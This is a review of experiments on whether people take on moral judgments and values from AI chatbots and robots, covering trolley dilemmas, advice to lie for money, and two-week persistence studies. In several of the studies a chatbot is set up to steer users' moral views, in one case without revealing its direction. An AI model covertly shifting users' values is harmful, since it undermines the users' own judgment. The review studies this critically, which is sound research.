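# Do people adopt an AI's moral values? Trust, over-trust and noticing when a machine judges differently

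## What does it mean to trust an AI's moral judgment?

Large language models (LLMs), such as the model behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them for meal plans and computer code, and some also ask them moral questions. Psychologists have been running experiments on how the answers affect the people who read them, and most of that evidence appeared in 2025 and 2026. Philosophers have debated for much longer whether anyone should accept a moral judgment just because someone else makes it.

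Someone who has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online, might ask a chatbot what to do. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used this case in an experiment, with LLM-written advice for each side. One text called the online sale "a fair market opportunity" and predicted that the uncle would understand. The other recommended keeping the promise because doing so "reinforces trust and integrity". A chatbot used this way is an artificial moral advisor, meaning an AI system that someone uses to find out what is right or wrong to do. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, reserve the term for systems designed for that purpose, but the wider sense fits current habits better because people also take moral questions to general-purpose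 chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Suppose the chatbot recommends taking the $300. A researcher can measure the seller's stated trust by asking how trustworthy the chatbot is, or behavioural trust by recording how far the seller's own judgment moves towards taking the money. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, from reliance, which is acting on their advice. The two measures often disagree. Landes and colleagues' participants rated a human advisor as more trustworthy than an LLM but moved equally far for both. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that people with a strong fear of making wrong decisions were more easily influenced by both ChatGPT and experts, and that this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. Conduct can differ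 from both measures. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed what they did when the choice had real stakes. Surveys of attitudes to AI are therefore poor evidence of how much AI influences people.

People can also shift their views for different reasons. Moral deference means accepting a verdict because of who or what gave it, without judging the reasons oneself. A seller defers if they keep the promise because the chatbot said so, but not if the chatbot's line about trust prompts them to remember what the uncle has done over the years and see for themselves that the promise matters. Many cases fall in between, where the advisor's word is one reason among several. Philosophers have many objections to moral deference, but it is not always a fault. Children defer to their parents, for example,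 and usually should.

The seller can also change their verdict about one laptop without changing their values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes values as guiding principles that reach beyond particular situations and consistently shape how a person judges them. Adopting an AI's value therefore means a lasting change in what a person treats as morally important, which shows in cases the AI never discussed. If the seller comes to think that promises generally give way to better offers, they should also be more willing to break a promise to drive a friend to the airport next month when a more attractive invitation arrives.

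Two parties can agree on a decision without sharing the value behind it. In an example from Park and colleagues, a parent might turn down a promotion to be present for their children, or to leave room for a bigger offer later. The study's 121 participants seemed to care about the difference. When choosing which of three AI advisors to consult, they most often (40% of choices) picked one that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision.

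### From asking to adopting

The worry that people will take on a machine's moral values depends on four steps. A person consults the system, moves towards its verdict, carries the change to new cases, and fails to notice that the system's values are flawed. Each step needs its own evidence, because a person can stop at any point. Many people ask for advice and ignore it, and someone who follows it once might still judge later cases as they did before.

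Usage records can show what people ask an AI, but little else. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Randomised experiments can show whether advice changes people's judgments, but a five-minute online study that measures judgment straight after the advice cannot show whether the change lasts. To find that out, researchers have to wait and then test people on new cases. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) claims to show lasting change, based on conversations in which the chatbot was instructed not to reveal which way it was steering people. To test whether users notice flawed moral judgment, researchers need a system with a known flaw and a way to check whether users spot it.

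Each link also matters on its own. If someone follows a single bad verdict, the uncle loses his laptop whether or not anybody's values change. Adopting an AI's values can be an improvement, as when a careless person learns from a chatbot to take promises seriously. It becomes a failure when the values are bad and the person cannot tell.

### Over-trust without an answer key

Over-trust means relying on a system more than the quality of its judgment warrants, so identifying it requires a measure of that quality. For a calculator, this is easy to get. If it shows 418 for 17 × 24, anyone can do the multiplication, get 408, and see that a person who copied down 418 relied on it too much. A few hundred such sums would give its error rate. In ethics, the measure is often missing. Myers and Everett point out that there is not always an established consensus on the right decision, and that rival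 ethical theories endorse incompatible acts, so a researcher who scores the advice has usually taken a side already. The difficulty is a matter of degree, since any serious theory would reject advice to torture someone for fun. But few people ask chatbots about such cases, and they tend to ask questions on which decent people disagree.

Researchers can still look for over-trust without settling who is right, for example by varying the quality of the advice. They can give some participants an advisor with a sensible record and others one that has talked nonsense, or show some participants good arguments and others absurd ones. If people shift their judgments equally far toward the advice in every group, their reliance doesn't depend on its quality. But as Landes and colleagues note, a good reason from an unreliable source is still a good reason, so someone who disregards an advisor's poor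 record may be judging the argument. It is harder to excuse people who shift just as far when the argument itself is poor.

Inconsistent advice gives a cleaner test of over-trust because it requires no ethical theory. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, treat it as uncontroversial that a reliable advisor must give the same advice on the same issue. If a chatbot recommends an act to half of its users and advises the other half against it, on the same facts, and both halves move towards the advice they read, then one half has moved away from the right answer, assuming there is one. (If both choices are permissible, nobody has gone wrong, though chance has still influenced what they chose.) The test shows that people as a group rely on the advice too much, but no individual user was necessarily foolish, since each saw only one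 answer.

The remaining test is whether people end up with views that they would reject on reflection. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, such as users who sent a message the chatbot had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". They found signs of actions at odds with the user's own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600, and no case of a distorted value judgment. They warn that these figures are probably too low, because people who regret something seldom return to tell the chatbot. A more basic problem is that someone whose values really have changed will reflect with the new values and may well approve of them. The test is therefore less reliable for deep or long-standing changes, the kind people fear most, than for shallow or recent ones.

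### Trolleys and the standard experiment

Most of the experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. The best known is the trolley problem, from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge or footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

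A utilitarian judgment favours the act with the best overall consequences, which in both versions of the trolley problem usually means sacrificing one person to save five. A deontological judgment follows duties, rights or rules even when breaking them would do more good. In Immanuel Kant's view, the best-known of this kind, pushing the stranger is wrong because it uses a human being as a means. It is less clear whether flipping the switch is wrong, because the one death is a side effect of saving the five. Most people approve of flipping the switch but disapprove of pushing the stranger.

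These cases suit experiments because they offer two options, each option belongs to a recognisable moral outlook, and people disagree enough for advice to push them either way. But Landes and colleagues object that hardly anyone will ever face such a choice. Most people, by contrast, have been tempted to break a promise to a relative. Willingness to sacrifice one person for five is also only one part of utilitarian thinking, so changing people's answers to trolley problems doesn't by itself make them utilitarians. Another part is impartial concern for everyone's welfare, strangers and family alike, which Myers and Everett test separately.

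Much later work follows the design of the 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked the chatbot in several wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it, and they kept three of each. A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents online and randomly assigned each one to the switch or bridge version of the trolley problem, to an answer for or against the sacrifice, and to one of two labels. One label correctly attributed the answer to an AI-powered chatbot, and the other falsely attributed it to a "moral advisor". Participants read the answer and then gave their own judgment.

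Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they read anything. If more people approve of the push after reading advice for it than after reading advice against it, the advice caused the difference. Because the words are the same under both labels, any gap between the labels comes from what people think of the source. But no group read no advice, so it is unclear whether the "for" text raised approval, the "against" text lowered it, or both. As planned in advance, the researchers also kept only the 767 people (41%) who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. This weakens the analysis because one text or label may be more memorable than another, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike.

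Later studies change one part of the experiment at a time. In some, participants give a judgment before and after the advice, which shows how much each person's judgment changes. *Justification optional*, with 1,269 participants, varied whether the advice came with any ethical justification. Wolff (2026), in a dissertation of four studies, varied how hard the dilemma was, how realistic the setting was, and whether people received conflicting advice.

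### How often people ask

Nobody has a good figure for how many people ask chatbots moral questions. The closest is Anthropic's count of conversations in which people seek personal guidance about what they themselves should do. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from separate users, and found that roughly 6% were of this kind. Health made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Ethics was one of five smaller categories that shared the remaining quarter or so. The ethics share understates the moral content because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and the laptop question, for example, could easily count as finance.

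The figures for ChatGPT depend heavily on the category. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49% of messages as "Asking", which includes plain requests for facts. Boston public radio station WBUR (2025) cites research that put relationship advice and talk about personal feelings at 1.9%. Newsday reports that OpenAI's broader category of "self-expression", which adds casual chat and personal reflection, has more than doubled since August 2024 to 9% of messages.

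Users hand moral judgments over to an AI less often than they ask it for guidance. Sharma and colleagues graded conversations from one week of December 2025 by how far the user delegated value judgments to Claude, and Anthropic published the rates. In about 1 conversation in 70, the delegation was mild, meaning the user sought Claude's opinion on a question of values but kept the final say. In about 1 in 210 it was moderate, and Claude acted as the arbiter of right and wrong. In about 1 in 2,100 it was severe, and the user systematically outsourced moral judgment. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, where the severe rate would mean nearly 48,000 conversations daily.

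All of these numbers come from the companies that sell the chatbots. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Academic studies provide more evidence about who asks chatbots for moral advice than about how many people do. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 US adults in 2025 and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two samples). This seems to be mainly because religious people seek more moral advice from everyone, including friends and family. In the discussions that *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) draws on, some people described using a chatbot to step back from their first emotional reaction to a dilemma, while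 others doubted that AI should have any part in shaping moral beliefs.

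## Does an AI's moral advice change people's judgments?

An AI's moral advice does change people's judgments, at least about the case it covers and for the few minutes after they read it. Krügel and colleagues published the first such result for ChatGPT in 2023. ChatGPT had given contradictory answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and they presented these answers as advice from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. The study had 24 groups because it combined two dilemmas, two opposing recommendations, two labels and three wordings of each recommendation.

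### Opposite advice, opposite majorities

In the bridge case, the majority's judgment depended on the advice. In a follow-up by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 63% of people who knew that the text came from ChatGPT thought it right to push the stranger after reading advice to do so, compared with 25% after reading advice against it. They ran the bridge case again in May 2023 (the experiment in *Justification optional*) and got much the same figures. The table gives the share who judged it right to push the stranger after reading advice that included an argument.

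| Experiment and label | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, "moral advisor" | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| 2023, "moral advisor" | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| 2023, ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |

The advice also shifted people's judgments in the switch case, but by less. In an interview with the University of Southern Denmark, the researchers said the bridge case was harder and that they suspected people are easier to sway when they are less sure what to do.

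Krügel and colleagues describe the effect of the advice as almost the same under both labels. That is accurate for the switch case, but in the bridge case the gap was 17 points narrower when people knew they were reading a chatbot's advice, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). In the follow-up, the gap was again narrower under ChatGPT's name, by 14 points, but this difference nearly vanished when the researchers removed the arguments and left only the recommendation. None of the differences between labels in the follow-up was significant. Naming ChatGPT may therefore weaken its advice a little, but at least two-thirds of the effect remained in both experiments. ChatGPT wrote every text under both labels, so the comparison cannot show how advice written by a person would have fared.

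After giving their judgment, participants also said what they would have judged without the advice, and 80% said they would have judged the same. These imagined judgments still leaned towards the advice in both dilemmas and under both labels. The lean shrank noticeably only in the bridge case, with the text credited to a moral advisor. If people could discount the advice correctly, their imagined judgments would be similar whichever text they had read. The 80% figure could still be accurate, because if 63% approve after one text and 25% after the other, the advice need only have changed the minds of about 19% of readers, averaged over the two groups. Fewer participants, 67%, thought that the others would have judged the same without advice.

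### The 1,084 people who dropped out of the analysis

All of these results come from the 767 people, out of 1,851, who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The preprint, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), reproduces the questionnaire, which shows two problems. People answered the questions about the advice and its source after they had judged the dilemma, so their own judgment could have affected their memory of the advice. The answer options also differed between groups. One group could choose "chatbot" where the other could choose "moral advisor", and one of those may have been easier to get right.

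The first problem could exaggerate the effect. Suppose the advice changes nobody's mind, and 40% of people approve of pushing the stranger. Suppose also that half of those who disagree with the advice they read later misremember it as agreeing with them, and so drop out of the analysis. Of 100 people who read advice to push, all 40 who approve would remain, along with 30 of the 60 who disapprove, so measured approval would be 57%. Of 100 who read advice not to push, all 60 who disapprove would remain, along with 20 of the 40 who approve, so measured approval would be 25%. The analysis would show a 32-point gap even though the advice had no effect.

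For this to explain the whole gap between 63% and 25%, people who disagreed with their text would have to pass the questions at less than half the rate of people who agreed with it. That would be a very large difference in forgetting, but it remains possible because 59% of the sample was excluded. An analysis of all 1,851 people would show how much of the gap remains, but the published article does not include one. The follow-up used the same rule for keeping participants, so its closely matching results do not rule out this explanation.

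### Arguing against a first answer

Another approach is to record people's judgments before they see the AI's argument, then check whether those judgments change. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, did this in person with 130 adults in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Each participant rated the sacrifice in both the switch and the footbridge dilemmas on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the case again. The researchers had prepared the arguments beforehand with GPT-4o, so everyone who gave the same first answer saw the same text.

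About a third crossed from one side of the scale to the other (32% in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case). Older people reversed more often than younger people in both the switch case (39% to 23%) and the footbridge case (41% to 32%), but with this many participants, the age difference could be chance (p = 0.08). Tamura and colleagues also measured how far people moved along the scale, and found that older adults clearly moved further in the switch case but not in the footbridge case.

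The older adults who reversed in the footbridge case also scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not. Tamura and colleagues suggest that they may have used the argument to avoid some hard thinking. But 84% of the younger group had used an LLM before, compared with only 12% of the older group, so novelty may account for part of the age difference. General trust in AI did not predict who reversed. Finding the decision difficult predicted reversal in both dilemmas, and low confidence predicted it in the switch case, which fits the hunch about uncertain people.

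The study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading a counterargument in between. Someone who first chose "somewhat inappropriate" needs to move only one step to count as a reversal, and some people would do that simply because they were asked again. The setting also encouraged participants to change their answers. An experimenter sat with them, repeated their answer, showed them a machine arguing against it, and only afterwards explained that the dilemmas had no correct answer. The arguments themselves therefore changed the minds of fewer than a third of the participants, but we can't tell from this study how many fewer. Tamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't attribute the effect to AI in particular, because no human argued the same case.

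Before any argument, 65% of participants approved of flipping the switch and 27% approved of pushing the man. These answers can serve as a baseline for Krügel and colleagues' study, which had no group without advice. If their American participants started from roughly the same place, the advice against pushing barely changed their judgments, since most already opposed it, and the advice in favour accounted for nearly all of the difference between the groups. The comparison is rough because it spans two countries and two questionnaires, but it suggests that the chatbot's advice led people to approve of an act they would ordinarily reject.

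### Advice to lie for money

People judging a trolley problem have no money at stake. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) looked at what people did when they could earn more by lying. Its 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the number, which earned them from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. One participant in ten, chosen by lottery, was paid. Because nobody else saw the die, the researchers could not identify individual liars, but they knew that honest reports would average 3.5.

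Some participants read no advice. The others read a short text before reporting, which urged them either to report honestly or to report a high number. People wrote some of the texts, and GPT-J, an open-source language model further trained on those human-written texts, wrote the rest. Half of the participants who read advice learned whether a person or GPT-J had written it, while the other half learned only that there was a 50% chance of each.

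Participants who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some of them were already lying. After AI advice to lie, the average rose to 4.59, and the share reporting a six rose from 21% to 32%, compared with about 17% expected from honest rolls. AI advice to be honest had no effect, with an average of 4.00. Advice written by people gave nearly identical results (4.58 for advice to lie and 3.92 for advice to be honest). Participants who were told that the advice to lie came from an AI still reported 4.61 on average. Those who had to guess whether a person or an AI had written the advice did no better than chance.

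This is the best-controlled of the experiments here, because it has a randomly chosen group without advice and measures conduct when money is at stake. It also suggests a less alarming reading of the influence, since the advice worked only when following it meant more money. Leib and colleagues think people may use such advice as an excuse that lets them take the profit and still think well of themselves. Among participants who knew their source, those who had read advice to lie rated over-reporting as more justifiable than those who had read advice to be honest, by 41 to 28 on a scale from 0 to 100. Even the higher figure is below the midpoint, so many of these people seem to have lied more without coming to think lying was fine. They also gave the ratings after reporting their number, when they had a reason to justify it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found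 that advice does not always affect conduct.

### Cadets who knew their advisor

Unlike the people in these experiments, the 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) had three months to get to know their advisor. During a course on military strategy, 41 cadets worked with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human, both of whom helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. Afterwards the cadets faced a hypothetical war with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about 4 million.

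The cadets first chose without advice. They then read their advisor's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing civilians, and chose again. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer. The same advisor then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

The robot persuaded 49% of its cadets at the first step, and the human persuaded 48%. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could easily have missed a 20-point difference, so the near tie is weak evidence that the two advisors were equally persuasive. Still, the result seems at odds with some cadets' comments about the robot, such as "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

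Tossell and colleagues report that 14 of the 30 cadets who had first shifted ended up at a different position from where they began. They call this a lasting change, which is misleading because the cadets gave all three answers in one session. Among everyone who finished away from their starting point, 19 had moved towards protecting civilians, as the latest recommendation advised, and only one had moved the other way, so the first recommendation had almost no remaining effect by the end.

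It is harder to say why the second recommendation prevailed. Cadets may have followed it because it came last or because it matched what most of them had leaned towards before receiving any advice. These explanations are hard to separate because every cadet received the recommendations in the same order. The study also had no comparison group of cadets who had met their advisor only briefly, so it cannot show whether three months together made the advice more persuasive.

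### A robot that only asks which one

An AI can affect moral judgment without recommending anything. Many robots ask for clarification as soon as an instruction is ambiguous, before their software checks whether the act is forbidden. A robot that would never punch anyone might therefore respond to an order to punch Sean by asking which Sean, and so appear willing to do it.

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) tested how a robot's clarifying question affects onlookers' moral judgments. Their 58 participants watched a video of a person and a humanoid robot in a laboratory with two computers, one of them running an experiment. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and most thought it plainly wrong. In a second video, half saw the person tell the robot to knock over "the computer",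 and the robot asked whether to knock over the one on the left or the right. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". When participants again rated knocking over a computer, approval had risen by about one standard deviation more in the first group than in the second, a large effect.

The paper's title claims more than this shows. Jackson and Williams themselves point out that the person's order, rather than the robot's question, may have made the act seem more acceptable, and that participants may have inferred that the computers were not important. Someone who infers this has changed their mind about the computers but may object to wrecking valuable equipment as much as before.

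*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) addressed the first of these doubts in a second experiment. It showed 80 people a video in which an office worker asks a robot to steal the cash box. Everyone saw the same request, but in one version the robot asked whether to steal the green box or the red one, and in the other it said that it could not steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible, so the robot's reply made a difference by itself. Nobody rated the theft beforehand, so either the question made stealing seem more acceptable or the refusal made it seem less so. The second possibility is hopeful for designers, because it would mean that a machine can strengthen a norm by refusing to break it.

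### One case at a time

These studies have different weaknesses, and they all found that what an AI says about a case can change how people judge it or what they do in it. The size of the change is much less certain. The largest figures, from the bridge dilemma, come from the samples that lost the most participants, and the third of participants who wavered in Tamura and colleagues' study includes everyone who would have wavered without the AI's advice.

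None of the experiments tested participants again a day or a week later. In 2019, Jackson and Williams asked whether a robot's influence would end as soon as people left the room.

The studies also did not test whether the change spread to a case the AI had not discussed. Krügel and colleagues' participants judged a single dilemma, and the cadets judged the same war three times. Tamura and colleagues came closest, since their participants judged two related dilemmas, the switch and the footbridge. If an argument about the switch had changed a general view about sacrificing one person for five, it should also have changed some answers about the footbridge. But every participant read a separate counterargument on each dilemma before answering it again, so any spillover from one to the other cannot be detected.

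## Do the changes last, and are they changes of values?

If the laptop seller has adopted a new value from the chatbot, and not just a new judgement about one laptop, the change should last and carry over to other promises. It should also affect related attitudes, such as how harshly the seller judges a colleague who lets someone down.

Persistence alone is weak evidence that someone's values have changed, because a person can remember a verdict on one case for years without thinking any differently about promises in general. A change that carries over to new cases is better evidence, but it can be short-lived. Someone who has just read a good argument for breaking a promise may be more relaxed about all promises for a few hours. A convincing result would be a change that still shows in new cases after a long gap. Several experiments from 2026 tested parts of this, but none tested people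 on new moral dilemmas weeks after the conversation.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

The boldest claim comes from *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue from duties and rules, and another to argue from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions, assigned at random, and gave a new judgment after each discussion. Each person had about 49 exchanges with the model, or two or three per dilemma. Two weeks later, they judged all the dilemmas alone again.

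Someone who approves of fewer sacrifices might care more about the rule against killing or less about how many people live, and counting approvals can't show which. Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation to tell these apart. It is a scoring method from memory research that Conway and Gawronski (2013) brought to moral dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*.

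### How process dissociation works

The method needs two versions of each dilemma. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, illustrate this with a driver who is about to hit a mother and child and can avoid them only by swerving. In the incongruent version, swerving would hit an old woman. Concern for the outcome favours swerving, because one person would die instead of two, while refusal to harm anyone favours driving on. In the congruent version, swerving would hit a group of children, so both considerations count against it.

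The scoring assumes that a person's answer follows the outcome with probability U. When it does not, the person rejects the harmful act out of aversion to harm with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. In congruent cases, both routes lead to rejection. In incongruent cases, following the outcome leads to acceptance, so only aversion to harm leads to rejection:

- Rejection rate in congruent cases = U + (1 − U) × D
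- Rejection rate in incongruent cases = (1 − U) × D

The utilitarian score, U, is the first line minus the second. The deontological score, D, is the incongruent rejection rate divided by (1 − U).

Someone who rejects the harmful act in 9 of 10 congruent cases and 5 of 10 incongruent ones has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. If a conversation persuades them to accept two more of the incongruent sacrifices, so that they reject only 3 of 10, U rises to 0.6 and D falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. Changing two answers out of 20 moves both scores, though it moves U more. If they instead become stricter in both kinds of case, and reject all 10 congruent cases and 6 of the incongruent ones, U stays at 0.4 and D rises to 1.

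D is undefined for someone who rejects every congruent act and accepts every incongruent one, because their U is 1 and the formula for D then divides zero by zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore dropped one person from their first study and four from their second, which removed a few of the most consistently utilitarian participants.

There is some evidence that the two scores measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task lowered U without affecting D, while encouraging empathy raised D without affecting U. But a high score doesn't show that someone follows Kant or utilitarianism, because answers can be consistent with a principle that the person doesn't hold. *Social class and moral judgment* therefore suggests calling U a tendency to maximise outcomes and D a tendency to reject harm. Ludwig and colleagues add that D is harder to interpret than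 U, because it seems to reflect both gut aversion to harm and conscious attention to moral rules.

### What remained after two weeks

Each version of GPT-4o moved people towards its own principles. The table gives average scores, standardised so that zero is the average across everyone and all three sessions. The gap rows give the difference between the groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is positive when the group that talked to the matching version scored higher.

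| | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, deontological version | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological score, utilitarian version | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gap (d) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian version | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian score, deontological version | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Gap (d) | −0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

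These are large differences for an online experiment. With a gap of 0.90, about 82% of one group would score above the other group's average, and with a gap of 0.53, about 70% would.

Over two weeks, the deontological gap shrank by about two-fifths and the utilitarian gap by a quarter. Lyu and colleagues describe this decay as slight, which understates the deontological change and is more accurate for the utilitarian one. They also conclude that the utilitarian shift was stable while the deontological one faded, because only the deontological fall was statistically significant. But the two falls were not very different (0.16 and 0.23 points), and in a study of this size, one can easily reach significance when the other does not.

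The first study had no group that answered the dilemmas three times without talking to an AI, so it can't show how far each version of the AI moved people from where they would have been anyway. Repeating the questions would affect both groups alike, though, so it can't explain the difference between them, and the difference at two weeks is good evidence that the conversations still affected people's answers after they ended. Of the 160 participants, 34 did not complete all three sessions, which could bias the results if those who disliked what they had been talked into were less likely to come back.

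### Is it "deep internalization"?

Lyu and colleagues say the lasting shift suggests "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". This is partly reasonable, because no chatbot was present at the final session, so people had no reason to agree with it out of politeness or to end an argument.

The final session used the same 20 dilemmas. Participants had already discussed each one with the AI and settled on an answer, so they could repeat their answers from memory. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this, but the dilemmas are memorable. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes one from the standard set, in which townspeople are hiding from murderous soldiers and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby whose noise would give them away. A person who has discussed that case and reached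 a decision may well remember the decision two weeks later, even after forgetting the argument.

Even sincere agreement with the AI about 20 separate cases would not amount to a new value. The conversations could have changed each verdict separately, or people could have kept the AI's verdicts out of deference. A better test would have had people discuss ten of the dilemmas and later judge the other ten, because a shift in the second set could not come from remembering what they had decided about the first.

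### Eleven new policies

The second study comes closer to testing transfer. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with the deontological version or the utilitarian version, or to judge them alone. Compared with people who judged alone, those who talked to the deontological version scored higher on deontology (d = 0.77), and those who talked to the utilitarian version scored higher on utilitarianism (d = 0.67). The deontological version also lowered utilitarian scores (d = −0.75), which it had not clearly done in the first study. These results confirm that both versions influenced people, but nobody returned for a later session.

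Everyone then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, none of which the AI had discussed. They rated each policy from 1 to 7, once for how much they agreed with it and once for how likely they were to vote for it. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty, gun restrictions and torture of terrorists.

Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological version raised people's deontological scores, which in turn reduced their agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction was about half a point, for abortion rights. The utilitarian version had no such effect on any policy. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who care about consequences still disagree about what the consequences will be.

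These are indirect effects, which are weaker evidence than a difference between groups. An indirect effect is the product of two numbers. For abortion rights, the first is how much the deontological version raised deontological scores (0.63), and the second is how much less people supported the policy for each extra point of score (about 0.8 points). Their product is the reported reduction of 0.52. Random assignment lets us conclude that the AI caused the rise in scores, but the link between scores and support is only a correlation. Religious participants, for instance, might both reject more harmful acts in the dilemmas and oppose abortion for reasons of their own, which would produce an indirect effect even if the AI had changed nobody's view of abortion. The simplest evidence would be lower average support among people who had talked to the deontological version, but the main text does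 not give that comparison.

The pattern of results is also odd. Coming to care more about duties and rights might lead someone to oppose torture and the death penalty, but it is less obvious why it would also lead them to oppose gun restrictions, legal prostitution and quarantine rules. Lyu and colleagues suggest that deontological thinking makes people wary of taking part in anything that might be wrong, so they prefer to leave existing policies alone.

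The deontological version may instead have got people into the habit of saying no, which they continued when judging the 11 proposals. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, point out that in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas the deontological answer is nearly always to do nothing. Someone who had grown reluctant to approve of any action would therefore look more deontological, whatever they thought about rules. To separate this reluctance from respect for moral rules, they add dilemmas in which a rule requires action, such as saving someone's life. They accept that a general preference for inaction can count as one kind of deontological response, but it is a much less substantial change than a new respect for rights. Asking people about proposals to abolish existing policies would help to tell these explanations apart.

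### A chatbot that pushed ratings towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, used more ordinary wrongs. Its 53 participants (average age 23) rated how immoral eight acts were from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes, about the act in four cases and about a harmless topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets, in the other four. They then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

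The chatbot tried to make participants more lenient if their first rating of an act was above 5, and stricter if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose between the two at random.

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average among the 26 people who had given a low enough rating and came back rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts participants had not discussed stayed near 5.5. The researchers conclude that the effect lasted and strengthened.

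The design makes this hard to establish because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle even without any persuasion. Suppose a student's rating of the teacher with the ruler varies from day to day around an average of 6. On the first day the student is annoyed with a teacher and rates the act 8. Two weeks later the student will probably give a lower number, because most of their ratings are below 8. A student who starts with an unusually low rating will probably give a higher one. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens whenever researchers select measurements for being high or low and then measure again. Here the chatbot always pushed in the direction that regression would take the rating anyway. The flat average for the undiscussed acts does not rule out regression, because high ratings that drift down and low ratings that drift up can cancel out.

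In a supplementary check, Teng and colleagues split the undiscussed acts by first rating to compare high ratings with high ratings and low with low. Immediately after the conversations, the ratings of discussed acts had moved and the matching ratings of undiscussed acts had not (p = 0.045 for leniency and p = 0.008 for strictness), which supports a real short-term effect. Over the next two weeks, high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same.

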